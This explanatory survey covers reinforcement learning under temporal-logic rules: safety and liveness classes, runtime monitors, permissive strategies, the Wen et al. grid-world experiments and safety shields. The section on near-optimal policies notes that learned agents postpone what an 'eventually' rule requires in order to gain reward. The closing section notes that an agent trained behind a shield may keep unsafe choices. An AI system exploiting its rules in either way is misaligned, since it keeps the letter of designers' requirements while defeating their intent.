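# Which Behavioural Requirements Can Be Guaranteed Without Losing Optimality

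## The requirements, the reward and what counts as a guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to favour actions that earn more numerical reward. Designers usually want more than high reward. A warehouse robot should move goods quickly without ever running into anybody, and a server should answer as many requests as it can without leaving any customer waiting forever. Rules like these apply to an agent's behaviour over its whole run. Computer scientists were writing them in formal logic to prove ordinary programs correct long before anyone applied them to agents that learn.

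We can determine mathematically whether an agent can obey a rule for certain and still earn as much reward as any rule-abiding agent could. It can for some kinds of rule, but for others it can only come close, or the answer depends on what the designer knows about the environment beforehand.

### A delivery robot as a Markov decision process

The usual model of an agent in its environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and, for every state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy (often called a "strategy" in the literature) is a rule for picking the next action. The choice may depend only on the current state or on the whole history, and it may be random. Following a policy in an MDP produces a run, an infinite sequence of states.

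Suppose a delivery robot starts in the hall of an office building and earns a reward of 1 whenever it arrives at the office with a parcel. The fast route takes one step but passes an open stairwell. The robot arrives with probability 0.99, and with probability 0.01 it falls, stays at the bottom and earns nothing more. The slow route takes two steps and has no risk. Returning from the office to the hall takes one safe step. From the hall the robot can also go to a charging station, which takes one step each way, and it can wait wherever it is. The battery never runs flat in this model, so charging does not help the robot earn more reward.

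There are two common ways to add up reward over an endless run. Discounted reward is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Long-run average reward is the limit, as N grows, of the expected total reward over the first N steps divided by N. The choice between them changes which route is better for the robot. With γ = 0.9, always taking the fast route has a discounted reward of 0.99/(1 − 0.99 × 0.81), about 5.00, and always taking the slow route has 0.9/(1 − 0.729), about 3.32. But the slow route has the higher long-run average. A robot that always takes the fast route delivers 99 parcels on average before it falls, so its long-run average is 0. A robot that always takes the slow route delivers one parcel every three steps forever, an average of 1/3.

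A designer who wants the long-run answer could push γ towards 1, and in this example the slow route becomes the better choice once γ exceeds 0.99. But that threshold equals the probability of getting past the stairwell, which the designer may not know. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that the critical discount factor depends on the unknown dynamics of the environment, and that learning algorithms become slow and unstable as γ nears 1. The paper favours average reward for tasks that never end, but its learning algorithms need an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and a stairwell with no way out breaks that condition.

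### Rules about endless runs

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced for program verification in 1977, is a language for stating rules about runs. Its formulas combine plain facts about a state, such as "the robot is in the stairwell", using "and", "or", "not" and a few operators about time. X φ means that φ holds at the next step, G φ means that φ always holds, and F φ means that φ eventually holds. φ U ψ means that φ holds until ψ does, and that ψ eventually holds. The operators can be nested, so GF φ means that φ holds infinitely often, and FG φ means that φ holds permanently from some point on.

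"Never enter the stairwell", G ¬stairwell, is a safety requirement. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definition now in general use: if a run violates a safety requirement, some finite opening stretch of the run already violates it in a way that nothing later can repair. Leslie Lamport writes in his course notes, *Session 9 Liveness*, that a finite portion of the run is enough to show the violation. Safety alone is easy to satisfy without doing anything useful, since a robot that waits in the hall forever never enters the stairwell.

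"Eventually reach the office", written F office, is a reachability requirement. If a robot meets it, we know after finitely many steps, but we can never be sure that the robot has failed, because a robot that hasn't arrived after a million steps may still arrive on the next one.

That second feature characterizes liveness. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, a requirement is a liveness requirement if every finite history has some continuation that satisfies it. "Eventually reach the office" qualifies, and so does "visit the charger again and again" (GF charger), which a finite history can neither confirm nor rule out. As *Reactive Safety* (2011) notes, a monitor watching a running system can therefore catch a safety violation but can never establish from a finite record that a liveness requirement has failed.

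The "some continuation" in the definition can be any sequence of states, including one the building does not permit. GF charger is therefore still a liveness requirement, even though a robot at the bottom of the stairwell will never see the charger again. So in a particular environment, an agent can lose all chance of satisfying a liveness requirement at a definite moment, and someone who knows the building can tell when that has happened.

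Fairness requirements are conditional liveness requirements, and the term has nothing to do with treating people equally. Strong fairness requires the robot to use the charger again and again if the charger is free again and again. Weak fairness requires this only if the charger stays free from some point on. Kazemi and colleagues define fairness more abstractly, as any satisfiable requirement whose truth doesn't change when a finite stretch is added to or removed from the front of a run. Nothing in the first thousand steps, for example, affects whether a run satisfies such a requirement.

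A probabilistic requirement, such as "fall with probability at most 0.05", applies to the distribution of runs that a policy produces, so a single run can neither satisfy nor violate it. The robot can take the fast route at most five times in its life, because five trips give a probability of falling of 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.049, and a sixth would raise it above 0.05. If the robot takes those five trips first and then switches to the slow route, its discounted reward is about 4.44, compared with 3.32 for the careful robot and 5.00 for the reckless one. The robot has to count its trips, so its policy cannot depend on the current state alone.

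### How the requirements nest

Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, classified requirements by how many of a run's opening stretches (its first step, its first two steps, and so on) must belong to a chosen set of good finite histories. The four basic classes are safety (all of them), guarantee (at least one), recurrence (infinitely many) and persistence (all but finitely many). Logical combinations of these give two more classes. "Guarantee" here means a reachability requirement and is unrelated to guarantees about an agent.

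| Class | What makes a run comply | Rule for the robot | In LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | The first H steps decide, for some fixed H | Reach the office within ten steps | office ∨ X office ∨ … , with up to ten X's |
| Safety | All opening stretches are good | Never enter the stairwell | G ¬stairwell |
| Guarantee | At least one is good | Eventually reach the office | F office |
| Obligation | A combination of safety and guarantee rules | Reach the office and never enter the stairwell | F office ∧ G ¬stairwell |
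| Recurrence | Infinitely many are good | Visit the charger again and again | GF charger |
| Persistence | All but finitely many are good | Eventually park at the charger for good | FG charger |
| Reactivity | A combination of recurrence and persistence rules | If parcels keep coming, keep visiting the office | GF parcel → GF office |

The finitary class, in this sense, comes from *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021); Manna and Pnueli used the same word for sets of finite histories. The finitary class is exactly the overlap of safety and guarantee. Both lie inside obligation, which is the overlap of recurrence and persistence, and all these classes lie inside reactivity. A "never" requirement counts as recurrence because, for example, a run always avoids the stairwell if and only if, again and again, its history so far is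 free of the stairwell.

"Within ten steps" belongs to a lower class than "eventually" because by the tenth step we know whether it has been met, whereas we can never know at any step that "eventually" has failed. According to *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025), the requirements that are both safety and guarantee are those that a formula can express with X as its only temporal operator. The distinction also matters for learning, since Yang and colleagues proved that only finitary rules allow a bound on the number of samples that holds in every environment.

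The top class is reactivity, and *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) restates the older result that every LTL formula is equivalent to a reactivity formula. The omega-regular requirements, which a finite automaton can check on infinite runs, include slightly more than LTL can express and have the same basic form. Theorists often rewrite them as parity objectives, which assign every state a number and require the smallest number seen infinitely often to be even. For the charger rule, the charger gets 0 and every other place gets 1. For more complicated rules, each state must also record which state the automaton is in.

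### Every rule has a safety part and a liveness part

Another distinction is between safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement, whether or not it can be expressed in LTL, is the intersection of a safety requirement and a liveness requirement. Their example is "until". "Stay out of the stairwell until you reach the office" requires that the robot not enter the stairwell before it first reaches the office (safety) and that it eventually reach the office (liveness).

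To prove this, let P be the set of runs that comply, and let S be the smallest safety requirement that contains P. S contains every run that never makes an irreparable mistake. Some runs in S may still fail P because they postpone forever something they should do. Let L be the set of all runs except those that are in S but not in P. Then a run is in P exactly when it is in both S and L. Suppose L were not a liveness requirement. Then some finite history would have all its continuations outside L, and therefore in S but not in P. Removing these continuations from S would leave a smaller safety requirement that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of S as the smallest.

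The theorem concerns sets of runs, so it does not supply a policy that satisfies both parts. Splitting off the safety part also does not make the remaining liveness part any easier. Manna and Pnueli show that the liveness part of a recurrence rule is in general another recurrence rule, and that the same holds for the other classes above safety.

### How strong the guarantee is, and when it applies

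Theorems about rule-abiding agents use different definitions of compliance. A policy satisfies a rule surely if every run it could produce complies, and almost surely if compliant runs have total probability one. Suppose a robot must keep returning to a charger that another robot occupies half the time, at random. If the first robot keeps trying, it will get in again and again with probability one. But no policy can rule out a run in which every attempt fails, so the robot can satisfy the rule almost surely but not surely.

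For safety rules in an MDP, the two standards are equivalent. Any violation occurs within finitely many steps, and every finite sequence of possible steps has positive probability, so a policy that violates the rule with probability zero cannot violate it at all. A probability threshold, such as the 0.05 for falling, is weaker than both standards.

Whether the guarantee covers the period of learning matters just as much. Yang and colleagues use the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard. After N sampled transitions, the algorithm outputs a policy whose value is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within ε of the best possible. N may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee covers only the final policy, so the robot may fall any number of times while it gathers samples. In this setting, it may reset itself to the hall after each fall.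 When the objective is a rule, the guarantee involves both the chance that learning produced a good policy and the chance that a good policy complies on a given run.

Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018), in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, study how well an agent can do under a stricter requirement, that its single continuous run, including learning, must satisfy the rule. Shields, which block or replace rule-breaking actions, serve the same aim for safety rules. A PAC guarantee can be enough for a robot that learns in simulation, but not for one that learns in a building where it could fall down the stairs.

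### What "optimal" is measured against

Křetínský and colleagues describe a robot that explores while avoiding collisions. Driving slowly makes collisions easier to avoid, but it slows exploration even where there is nothing to hit. They use two values to measure such losses. Val is the best expected long-run average that any policy can reach, and sVal is the best that a policy can reach if it surely obeys the rule.

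The same pair of yardsticks works for discounted reward. The gap between the best unconstrained value and the value an agent actually earns is the sum of two losses:

- the cost of the rule, which is the best unconstrained value minus the best compliant value;
- the cost of guaranteeing it, which is the best compliant value minus what the agent with the guarantee earns.

With γ = 0.9, the rule against the stairwell lowers the most reward the robot can earn from 5.00 to 3.32, a loss of 1.68, or about a third. Guaranteeing the rule loses no further reward, because if the fast route is removed from the list of actions and the robot maximises reward over what remains, it still earns the full 3.32. People who complain that a safe agent performs worse are often looking at the loss caused by the rule itself, which no method of enforcement can recover. Only a different rule or a different measure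 of reward would change that loss. For example, this rule does not reduce the robot's long-run average reward.

The charger rule gives the opposite result under long-run average reward. Suppose the robot repeats a cycle of k slow deliveries and one trip to the charger. It earns k/(3k + 2) per step, which is 0.331 for k = 100, against an unconstrained best of 0.333. Raising k brings the average as close to that best as desired, so the rule does not lower the optimal value, but every fixed k falls slightly short of it. Kazemi and colleagues analyse a two-state version in which the average is k/(k + 2). There, a policy that increases k forever earns the best average but needs unlimited memory, and every finite-memory policy that satisfies the rule with probability one earns less. This is why so many theorems in the area guarantee only near-optimality, within some chosen ε. Křetínský and colleagues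 note that in some MDPs no policy attains sVal exactly, even when the whole model is known.

Other authors adapt the benchmark to their setting. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, compare only compliant strategies and score each by the reward it earns when the environment behaves least favourably. Kazemi and colleagues use the best average reward among the policies that maximise the probability of compliance, which still makes sense when no policy is certain to comply.

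### What the designer knows beforehand

In classical verification the designer has the full model, including the probabilities, while in ordinary reinforcement learning the agent has only samples. Křetínský and colleagues study a setting between these two, where the agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and discovers the rewards as it acts. They also assume a known lower bound on the probability of any possible transition. Wen and colleagues assume that the moves available to the agent and its environment are known and only the reward is unknown.

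How much of this knowledge an agent needs depends on the rule. To be certain of staying out of the stairwell, the robot only needs to know that the fast route can lead there, because it must then avoid that route however small the risk. To follow the rule that allows a fall with probability up to 0.05, it also needs to know the risk per trip. It can take the fast route five times if the risk is 1 in 100, and 51 times if it is 1 in 1,000. A robot that starts with no model and no outside help cannot be sure of keeping even the simpler rule, because it cannot tell the fast route from a harmless one until something goes wrong.

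## 2000 to 2015: safety rules separate from reward, "eventually" rules do not

An outside monitor can supply some of the knowledge that an agent lacks. Monitors in firewalls and operating systems check a running program's actions and step in when an action would break a rule. About fifteen years before Wen and colleagues combined temporal-logic rules with learning from an unknown reward, computer security theorists worked out which rules a monitor can enforce.

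### Enforcing a rule by halting the program

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) considered monitors that observe a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break the rule. Such a monitor has access only to the steps so far, not to the program's code, what the program will do later, or other runs it might have produced.

This lack of information limits what the monitor can enforce. The rule must judge each run on its own, because the monitor observes only one. If the rule rejects a finite history, it must also reject every continuation, because the program might stop there without correcting the violation. If the rule rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps, because otherwise the monitor would never have a point at which to halt the program. A rule that meets these conditions is a safety requirement, so a monitor that can only halt a program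 can enforce only safety requirements.

One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only needs to record whether the program has read a file yet. Another example concerns a shop that takes payment. A monitor can stop the shop from doing anything other than serving a customer who has paid, but it cannot make the shop serve the customer. A shop that takes the money and then does nothing breaks no safety rule. A monitor also cannot enforce limits on information flow, because whether a program leaks a secret depends partly on what it would have done in other runs. A single run is also not enough to determine whether a program satisfies "fall with probability at most 0.05".

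Safety rules are easy to combine because two monitors running side by side enforce both of their rules. A monitor for a strict rule also enforces any looser one, but Schneider warns that the stricter rule may forbid harmless runs too, and in the extreme case it forbids every run. Forbidding harmless runs may reduce the reward an agent can earn, so the designer wants to forbid no more than the rule requires.

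### Holding actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a more powerful monitor, which can suppress actions that the program attempts and insert actions on its behalf. The monitor's visible output must always obey the rule, and a run that already obeys the rule must pass through unchanged. By this standard, a monitor that can only halt the program enforces exactly the safety rules, provided that a computer can decide whether a finite history complies and that doing nothing counts as compliance.

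An editing monitor can enforce more than that. It queues the program's actions while the program continues as if they had been carried out, and releases them once the whole sequence so far is legal. This works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties, where an endless run complies if and only if infinitely many of its opening stretches comply. These properties include every safety rule and some liveness rules, such as the rule that a program which does anything at all must eventually perform an audit. To enforce that rule, the monitor holds back every action until the program performs the audit, then releases them all together.

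However, the monitor doesn't make the program perform the audit. If the program never does, none of its actions take effect, and the empty run counts as compliant. In practice the monitor enforces "no effects before the audit", which is much weaker than what most people would want from "eventually audit".

Even this monitor cannot enforce some liveness rules. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens, and it always opens the next file before closing the previous one. The run complies because each file is eventually closed, but a file is always open after the first step, so the monitor can never legally release the queue. Some actions also cannot wait in a queue. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email whose reply the program needs before it can continue. A robot's movements cannot wait either, because a monitor cannot simulate the result of crossing a corridor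 while it holds the movement back.

### Listing every allowed move

Halting also works poorly for robots. On a slippery ramp, a fall may become unavoidable several steps before it happens, so stopping the robot's program at the last moment won't help. To guarantee that the rule is kept, a controller has to look ahead, which requires a model of what can happen.

*Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) uses a game on a finite graph, where the controller chooses the next position at some positions and the environment chooses at the others. A strategy may allow several moves at a position, and it is winning if every run it allows complies with the rule, whatever the environment does. One strategy is more permissive than another if it allows all the other's runs and more, and a maximally permissive strategy allows every run that any winning strategy allows. The motivation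 was practical. If a fault temporarily blocks one move, a permissive controller may have another available, and engineers can refine the controller later without starting again.

Safety games always have a maximally permissive strategy, and it's easy to compute:

1. Start with all positions that are not themselves forbidden.
2. Remove any position where the controller moves and every available move leads outside the set.
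3. Remove any position where the environment moves and at least one move leads outside the set.
4. Repeat until nothing more can go.

The environment can force the run into a forbidden position from any removed position. If the run starts in the remaining set, the controller can keep it there. The strategy "make any move that stays in the set" therefore wins, and it allows every move that a winning strategy could make. It also needs no memory. For the delivery robot, we can treat chance as an opponent who decides whether the robot falls. The procedure removes the stairwell and then the fast route, and keeps the slow route, the charger and waiting.

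There is usually no such strategy for "eventually reach the office". Suppose the robot may wait in the hall. For every number k, the strategy "wait k steps, then take the slow route" complies. A strategy that included all of these would have to permit one more step of waiting at every point, so it would also permit the robot to wait forever, which breaks the rule. Any winning strategy must therefore limit the waiting, and a slightly more permissive winning strategy would allow one more step.

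Bernet and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If a game has a maximally permissive strategy, every run that stays among the winning positions meets the requirement, so the game is effectively a safety game.

### When an "eventually" rule is really a safety rule

A rule can contain the word "eventually" and still have a maximally permissive strategy. In *Reactive Safety*, Rüdiger Ehlers and Bernd Finkbeiner give the example of a coffee machine. When somebody presses the coffee button, the machine must either signal a failure at the next step or eventually brew coffee. When somebody presses the emergency button, it must stop brewing at once and never brew again. Taken as a set of runs, the two rules together are not a safety requirement, because there is no limit on how long the coffee may take. But the machine doesn't control the buttons. If it leaves a request open, somebody may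 press the emergency button before the coffee comes, and then it can no longer keep both rules. So it has to settle every request at the next step, and for any machine that can be built, the two rules together are equivalent to a safety requirement.

They call a requirement "reactively safe" if every system that violates it has some finite history after which no system could still guarantee compliance. They also proved that a requirement is reactively safe exactly when we can check whether a system meets it by testing whether all the system's runs satisfy some ordinary safety rule. Wen and colleagues pointed out that we can therefore replace a reactively safe rule with a safety rule that allows the same strategies, and that the resulting safety game has a maximally permissive strategy. The converse follows from the theorem by Bernet and colleagues.

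A maximally permissive strategy exists exactly when an agent that always remains able to comply does comply. A robot that always remains able to avoid the stairwell does avoid it, but a robot can wait in the hall forever, still able to reach the office, and never get there. In the worst case, testing whether a formula meets this condition takes time doubly exponential in the formula's length.

For all other rules, Bernet and colleagues settled for a strategy that includes every memoryless winning strategy, meaning every winning strategy that looks only at the current position. They call such a strategy "permissive" and proved that every parity game has one with finite memory. The construction adds counters to the game. For the rule "visit the charger again and again", a counter records how many steps have passed since the last visit, and the strategy must never let it exceed the number of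 other positions. Every memoryless winning strategy stays within this limit, because exceeding it would mean returning to a position without visiting the charger, and the strategy could then repeat that loop forever. The counter turns the liveness game into a safety game, whose maximally permissive strategy is a permissive strategy for the original game.

This choice of counter is somewhat arbitrary, since a larger limit would also work and would be more permissive. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) instead compares strategies by the average number or weight of the moves they block. One can compute a most permissive winning strategy under this measure.

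### Learning inside the permissive strategy

Wen and colleagues used the choices left open by a permissive strategy to earn reward. In their setting, an agent and its environment take turns in a finite, deterministic game. Only the reward is unknown, and the agent sees it only for the moves it makes. The agent can keep the rule whatever the environment does, and the aim is to find the winning strategy with the best worst-case discounted reward.

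Their algorithm has two stages. The first computes a permissive strategy and builds it into the game, adding the strategy's memory to the states and deleting every move it rules out. Every run of the new game satisfies the rule, so the second stage only has to learn to earn reward. It uses maximin-Q learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that follows from making move a in state s. After each move, it shifts the estimate towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. V(s′) is the largest estimate in s′ if the agent moves next and the smallest if the environment does.

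If the permissive strategy is maximal, this division preserves optimality because deleting moves removes no winning strategy. The best strategy in the smaller game is therefore also the best winning strategy in the original one. The agent also obeys the rule while it learns, because forbidden moves are never available to it. Later work on shields uses the same idea.

The theorem covers rules of the form φ₀ ∧ G φ₁, where φ₀ and φ₁ contain no temporal operator except a "next" in front of single facts. φ₀ constrains the start, and φ₁ must hold at every step. "Never enter the stairwell" has this form. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file also does, once the state records whether the program has read one. For such rules, the algorithm can compute a memoryless maximally permissive strategy in time proportional to the size of the formula and the number of moves in the game.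 The theorem shows that the algorithm's output is a winning strategy with the best worst-case discounted reward.

Optimality is guaranteed only in the limit. Maximin-Q learning converges under the usual conditions for such methods, but the theorem does not bound the number of steps needed to reach a good enough strategy. Other safety rules also have maximally permissive strategies, but computing them can take doubly exponential time.

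### A game with no optimal strategy

Wen and colleagues also give a small game in which no finite-memory strategy is optimal. It has two states, s₀ and s₁, and no opponent. In s₀ the agent can take action a₀, which keeps it there, or a₁, which takes it to s₁. Both actions give a reward of 10. In s₁ the only action is a₂, which gives no reward. The rule is F b₂, where b₂ holds in s₁, so the agent must eventually go there.

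Let the discount factor be 0.9, the value they use in their experiments. Suppose the agent starts in s₀, takes a₀ k times and then a₁, and suppose that a₂ keeps it in s₁ from then on. Its discounted reward is

10 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ᵏ) = 100 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ⁺¹).

With no delay, the agent earns a total reward of 10. Repeating a₀ ten times first raises this to 68.6, twenty times to 89.1 and fifty times to 99.5. After k repetitions, one more adds 10 × 0.9ᵏ⁺¹, so the total approaches 100 but never reaches it. The agent can earn exactly 100 only by staying in s₀ forever, which breaks the rule. If a₂ led back to s₀ instead, visiting s₁ would reduce the total much less. The agent would then earn at most 100 − 10 × 0.9ᵏ⁺¹, but it would still gain from every further delay.

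The authors conclude that an optimal strategy would need infinite memory, but even infinite memory wouldn't help, because every compliant run visits s₁ at some point and so earns less than 100. For the charger rule under long-run average reward, by contrast, infinite memory is enough to reach the best average exactly.

The best value without the rule is 100, and the least upper bound over strategies that comply with the rule is also 100. However, no compliant strategy reaches 100, and those that come close do so by delaying what the rule requires.

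### The grid-world experiments

In the first experiment, two robots take turns on a square grid. The environment's robot must move to a neighbouring cell each turn, while the agent's robot may move or stay. The agent's robot must never collide with the other, and it earns a reward of 1 whenever its move leaves the two robots diagonal to each other. The agent doesn't know the reward rule beforehand.

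On a 4-by-4 grid, the learned values settled at 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, depending on the starting position. These values are optimal from every starting position, as the theorem predicts for a safety rule. A robot that needs at least k moves before it can earn a reward can collect at most 0.9ᵏ/(1 − 0.9), which gives the same four values for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

The method was slow even on small problems. On a 3-by-3 grid, the reduced game had 120 states. Extracting the strategy on a laptop took a tenth of a second, and learning took about 4 seconds. On a 10-by-10 grid, the game had 19,440 states, extraction took 5 minutes, and learning took nearly 13 minutes over 15.6 million iterations.

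The second experiment added a liveness rule. If the other robot keeps visiting two opposite corners of the grid, the agent's robot must keep visiting the remaining two. In principle the rule should reduce the reward by almost nothing, since the robot could follow its old optimal strategy for as long as it liked between visits. But the new rule has no maximally permissive strategy, and the permissive strategy used in the experiment left out the strategies with long delays. The learned values on the 4-by-4 grid all stayed below about 5.5. The robot still kept the rule, but leaving out those strategies had removed a large part of the achievable reward before learning began.

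The third experiment measured how much of such a loss a longer delay can recover. The robot, now on a 3-by-3 grid, had to visit either of two corners repeatedly while avoiding collisions. The experiment first extracted a memoryless permissive strategy. It then replaced the liveness rule with a requirement that the number of moves since the robot's last visit to either corner stay below a limit. This is a safety rule, so each version of it has a maximally permissive strategy.

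| Counter limit | Highest discounted reward | Learning time (seconds) | Iterations (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (memoryless strategy) | 5.74 | 9.9 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 8.09 | 9.7 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 8.87 | 16.0 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 9.24 | 27.3 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 9.46 | 41.5 | 0.83 |
| 14 | 9.70 | 83.9 | 1.72 |
| 20 | 9.86 | 275.9 | 5.34 |

A robot that earned a reward on every move would collect 10. With a limit of c, the values in the table all equal 10 − 0.9ᶜ/(1 − 0.9ᶜ), which is what a robot earns if it first collects c rewards in a row and then misses one in every c moves. We would expect these values from a robot that gives up one reward per corner visit and delays each visit as long as the counter allows. The memoryless strategy fits the same formula with c = 2, so that robot was missing about every other reward.

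### Near-optimal policies and postponement

"Eventually" rules are much easier to handle if near-optimal reward is enough. In *Probably Approximately Correct Learning in Stochastic Games with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Wen and Topcu (2016) allow random transitions and consider rules that a deterministic Büchi automaton can check. The automaton accepts a run if the run visits certain automaton states infinitely often, which covers "eventually" and "again and again". If the agent can keep the rule at all, then for every ε > 0 there is a memoryless strategy that keeps it with probability 1 and whose discounted reward is within ε of the optimum. They also give a PAC algorithm that learns such a strategy.

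In the two-state game, such a strategy can take a₁ with a small probability p at every step and a₀ otherwise. The agent then reaches s₁ with probability one, and if it stays there, its expected reward is 10/(0.1 + 0.9p). To come within 1 of the limit of 100, p must be at most about 0.0011, and the agent then takes about 890 steps on average to leave s₀. An agent that counts its steps can earn as much by taking a₀ only 43 times and then leaving. *Reinforcement Learning With High-Level Task Specifications* (Wen, 2019) shows a randomised strategy learned for a grid world, in which some actions have a high probability and others a very small one.

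Both strategies satisfy the theorem, but both arguably serve the designer's intent poorly. The formula doesn't favour early compliance, so if the reward favours delay, a better learning algorithm, with a smaller ε, produces longer delays. Somebody who tells a robot to take out the rubbish eventually wouldn't expect better learning to make it take longer.

This only happens when the rule and the reward conflict. The delivery robot earns its reward at the office, so it has no reason to wait when the rule is "eventually reach the office". It does have a reason to wait when the rule is "visit the charger again and again", because visits to the charger earn no reward and take time away from deliveries.

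### Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

The counters in the third experiment suggest fixing the liveness rule by limiting how long the agent may take. Because "Visit a corner within every 20 moves" is a safety rule, the theorem on optimal strategies applies to it. Any strategy that follows it also satisfies the original liveness rule. The designer chooses the maximum delay, so the agent can no longer gain reward by extending it.

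The deadline reduces reward and adds computation. In the experiment, a limit of 14 left the reward 0.30 short of the maximum of 10. Raising the limit to 20 cut the shortfall to 0.14, but learning took more than three times as long. The state has to include the counter, so every increase in the limit makes the game larger.

Schneider discusses a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set time. If the rule counts seconds, a monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the rule counts the program's own steps, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before the last permitted step. The program then never breaks the rule, but the person waiting never gets the resource. The permissive strategy for a game avoids this outcome because the run never ends and the strategy deletes in advance every move after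 which the agent could miss the deadline.

Deadlines don't work for every environment. In the earlier example, another robot occupies the charger half the time, at random, so the first robot cannot guarantee the rule "never fail 20 times in a row". Any given series of 20 attempts fails completely with a probability of about one in a million, so in an endless run this will eventually happen, on average after about two million attempts. The same is true of any other fixed limit, so the robot almost surely breaks every deadline version of the liveness rule, even though it almost surely keeps the liveness rule itself.

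## From 2017: enforcing safety rules while an agent learns

Wen and colleagues built the rule into the game that their agent learned to play. The agent kept a separate estimate for every move in every position, which works on a small grid but not for an agent that sees camera images. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017, published at a conference in 2018), moved the rule into a separate component, the shield, which blocks actions that could lead to a violation. The method doesn't depend on how the agent picks actions, so the agent can be a neural network. The shield needs a model of only the parts of the environment that matter for safety, which is often much smaller than a model of the whole environment.

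### Building a shield

The designer supplies an automaton for the safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, called an abstraction. The abstraction groups states under coarse labels, such as "between 3 and 4 litres of water in the tank", and describes which labels can follow each action. It contains no probabilities or rewards. It may include events that never happen, but it must include every event that can happen.

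The automaton and the abstraction together form a safety game in which the environment chooses the next label and the agent chooses an action. The same backward search that finds a maximally permissive strategy finds the situations from which the agent can always follow the rule.

Suppose the delivery robot works on a floor of nine cells:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | T1 | T2 | T3 |
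| **Middle** | M1 (parcels) | M2 | M3 (office) |
| **Bottom** | B1 (wet) | B2 (wet) | B3 (stairwell) |

The robot can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. On a wet cell it may slide one cell to the right, whatever action it takes. The search goes as follows:

1. Remove B3, the forbidden cell.
2. Remove B2, because every action there may end in B3.
3. Remove B1, because every action there may end in B2.
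4. Stop, because in each of the other six cells the robot can at least stay put.

The shield allows every action that is certain to end in one of the six remaining cells, so it blocks only the moves down from the middle row. It blocks the move from M1 to B1 even though B1 is two cells from the stairwell, because once the robot is on B1, nothing it does is certain to prevent a fall.

This rule depends only on where the robot is, but other safety rules need memory. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank, which must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. After each switch, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states: 100 water levels times six valve histories, plus one state for a broken rule and one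 for behaviour that the abstraction excludes. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could fill the tank.

### Why the best safe policy survives

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that these shields have two properties, correctness and minimum interference. Correctness means every run obeys the rule, whatever the agent tries to do, and the agent always has at least one allowed action. Minimum interference means the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction and the history so far, it would create a risk of violation that no later behaviour could remove.

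The proof of minimum interference turns the abstraction into an MDP in which every possible next label has the same probability. The shield blocks an action only if the environment could force a violation after it, and such a violation has positive probability in that MDP.

If the abstraction captures exactly what can happen, minimum interference ensures that the shield never changes what a rule-abiding policy does, and correctness ensures that it blocks every violation. The best rule-abiding policy therefore remains available, as it does with a maximally permissive strategy. Correctness alone would not guarantee this, since a shield that makes the robot wait in M1 forever is also correct.

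### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

A list of allowed actions works only with learning algorithms that accept one, but several popular algorithms have versions that do. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that gives these algorithms the shield's yes or no for each action. A post-posed shield works with any agent, including one that has finished training.

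In both arrangements, the shield and the environment together form an ordinary MDP, so a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges here. This argument has two conditions:

- **The shield must not change over time.** If it picks replacement actions at random, their probabilities must stay the same.
- **The agent must be able to observe the shield's state.** An agent that sees the water level but not how long the valve has been open will find that the shield sometimes overrules "close" and sometimes doesn't, for no visible reason.

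*RECREG* (2026) relaxes the first condition for Q-learning. It proves that the estimates can still converge to the values for the final, correct shield even if the shield changes during learning. The proof treats each disagreement between the current shield and the final one as an error in the update.

An agent with a post-posed shield also needs a rule for which action to credit when the shield overrides its choice. Suppose the robot in M1 chooses "down" and the shield makes it stay. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in *Communications of the ACM*, advise crediting the result to "stay", the action the robot carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues do this too, and they offer two ways to update "down" as well, with a penalty or with the same reward as "stay".

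Behind the shield, "down" has the same effect as staying, so it makes sense to give it the same reward. The agent may therefore learn a policy that chooses "down", which is harmless as long as the shield remains in place. The penalty doesn't make it safe to remove the shield either, because the final policy may still contain unsafe choices.

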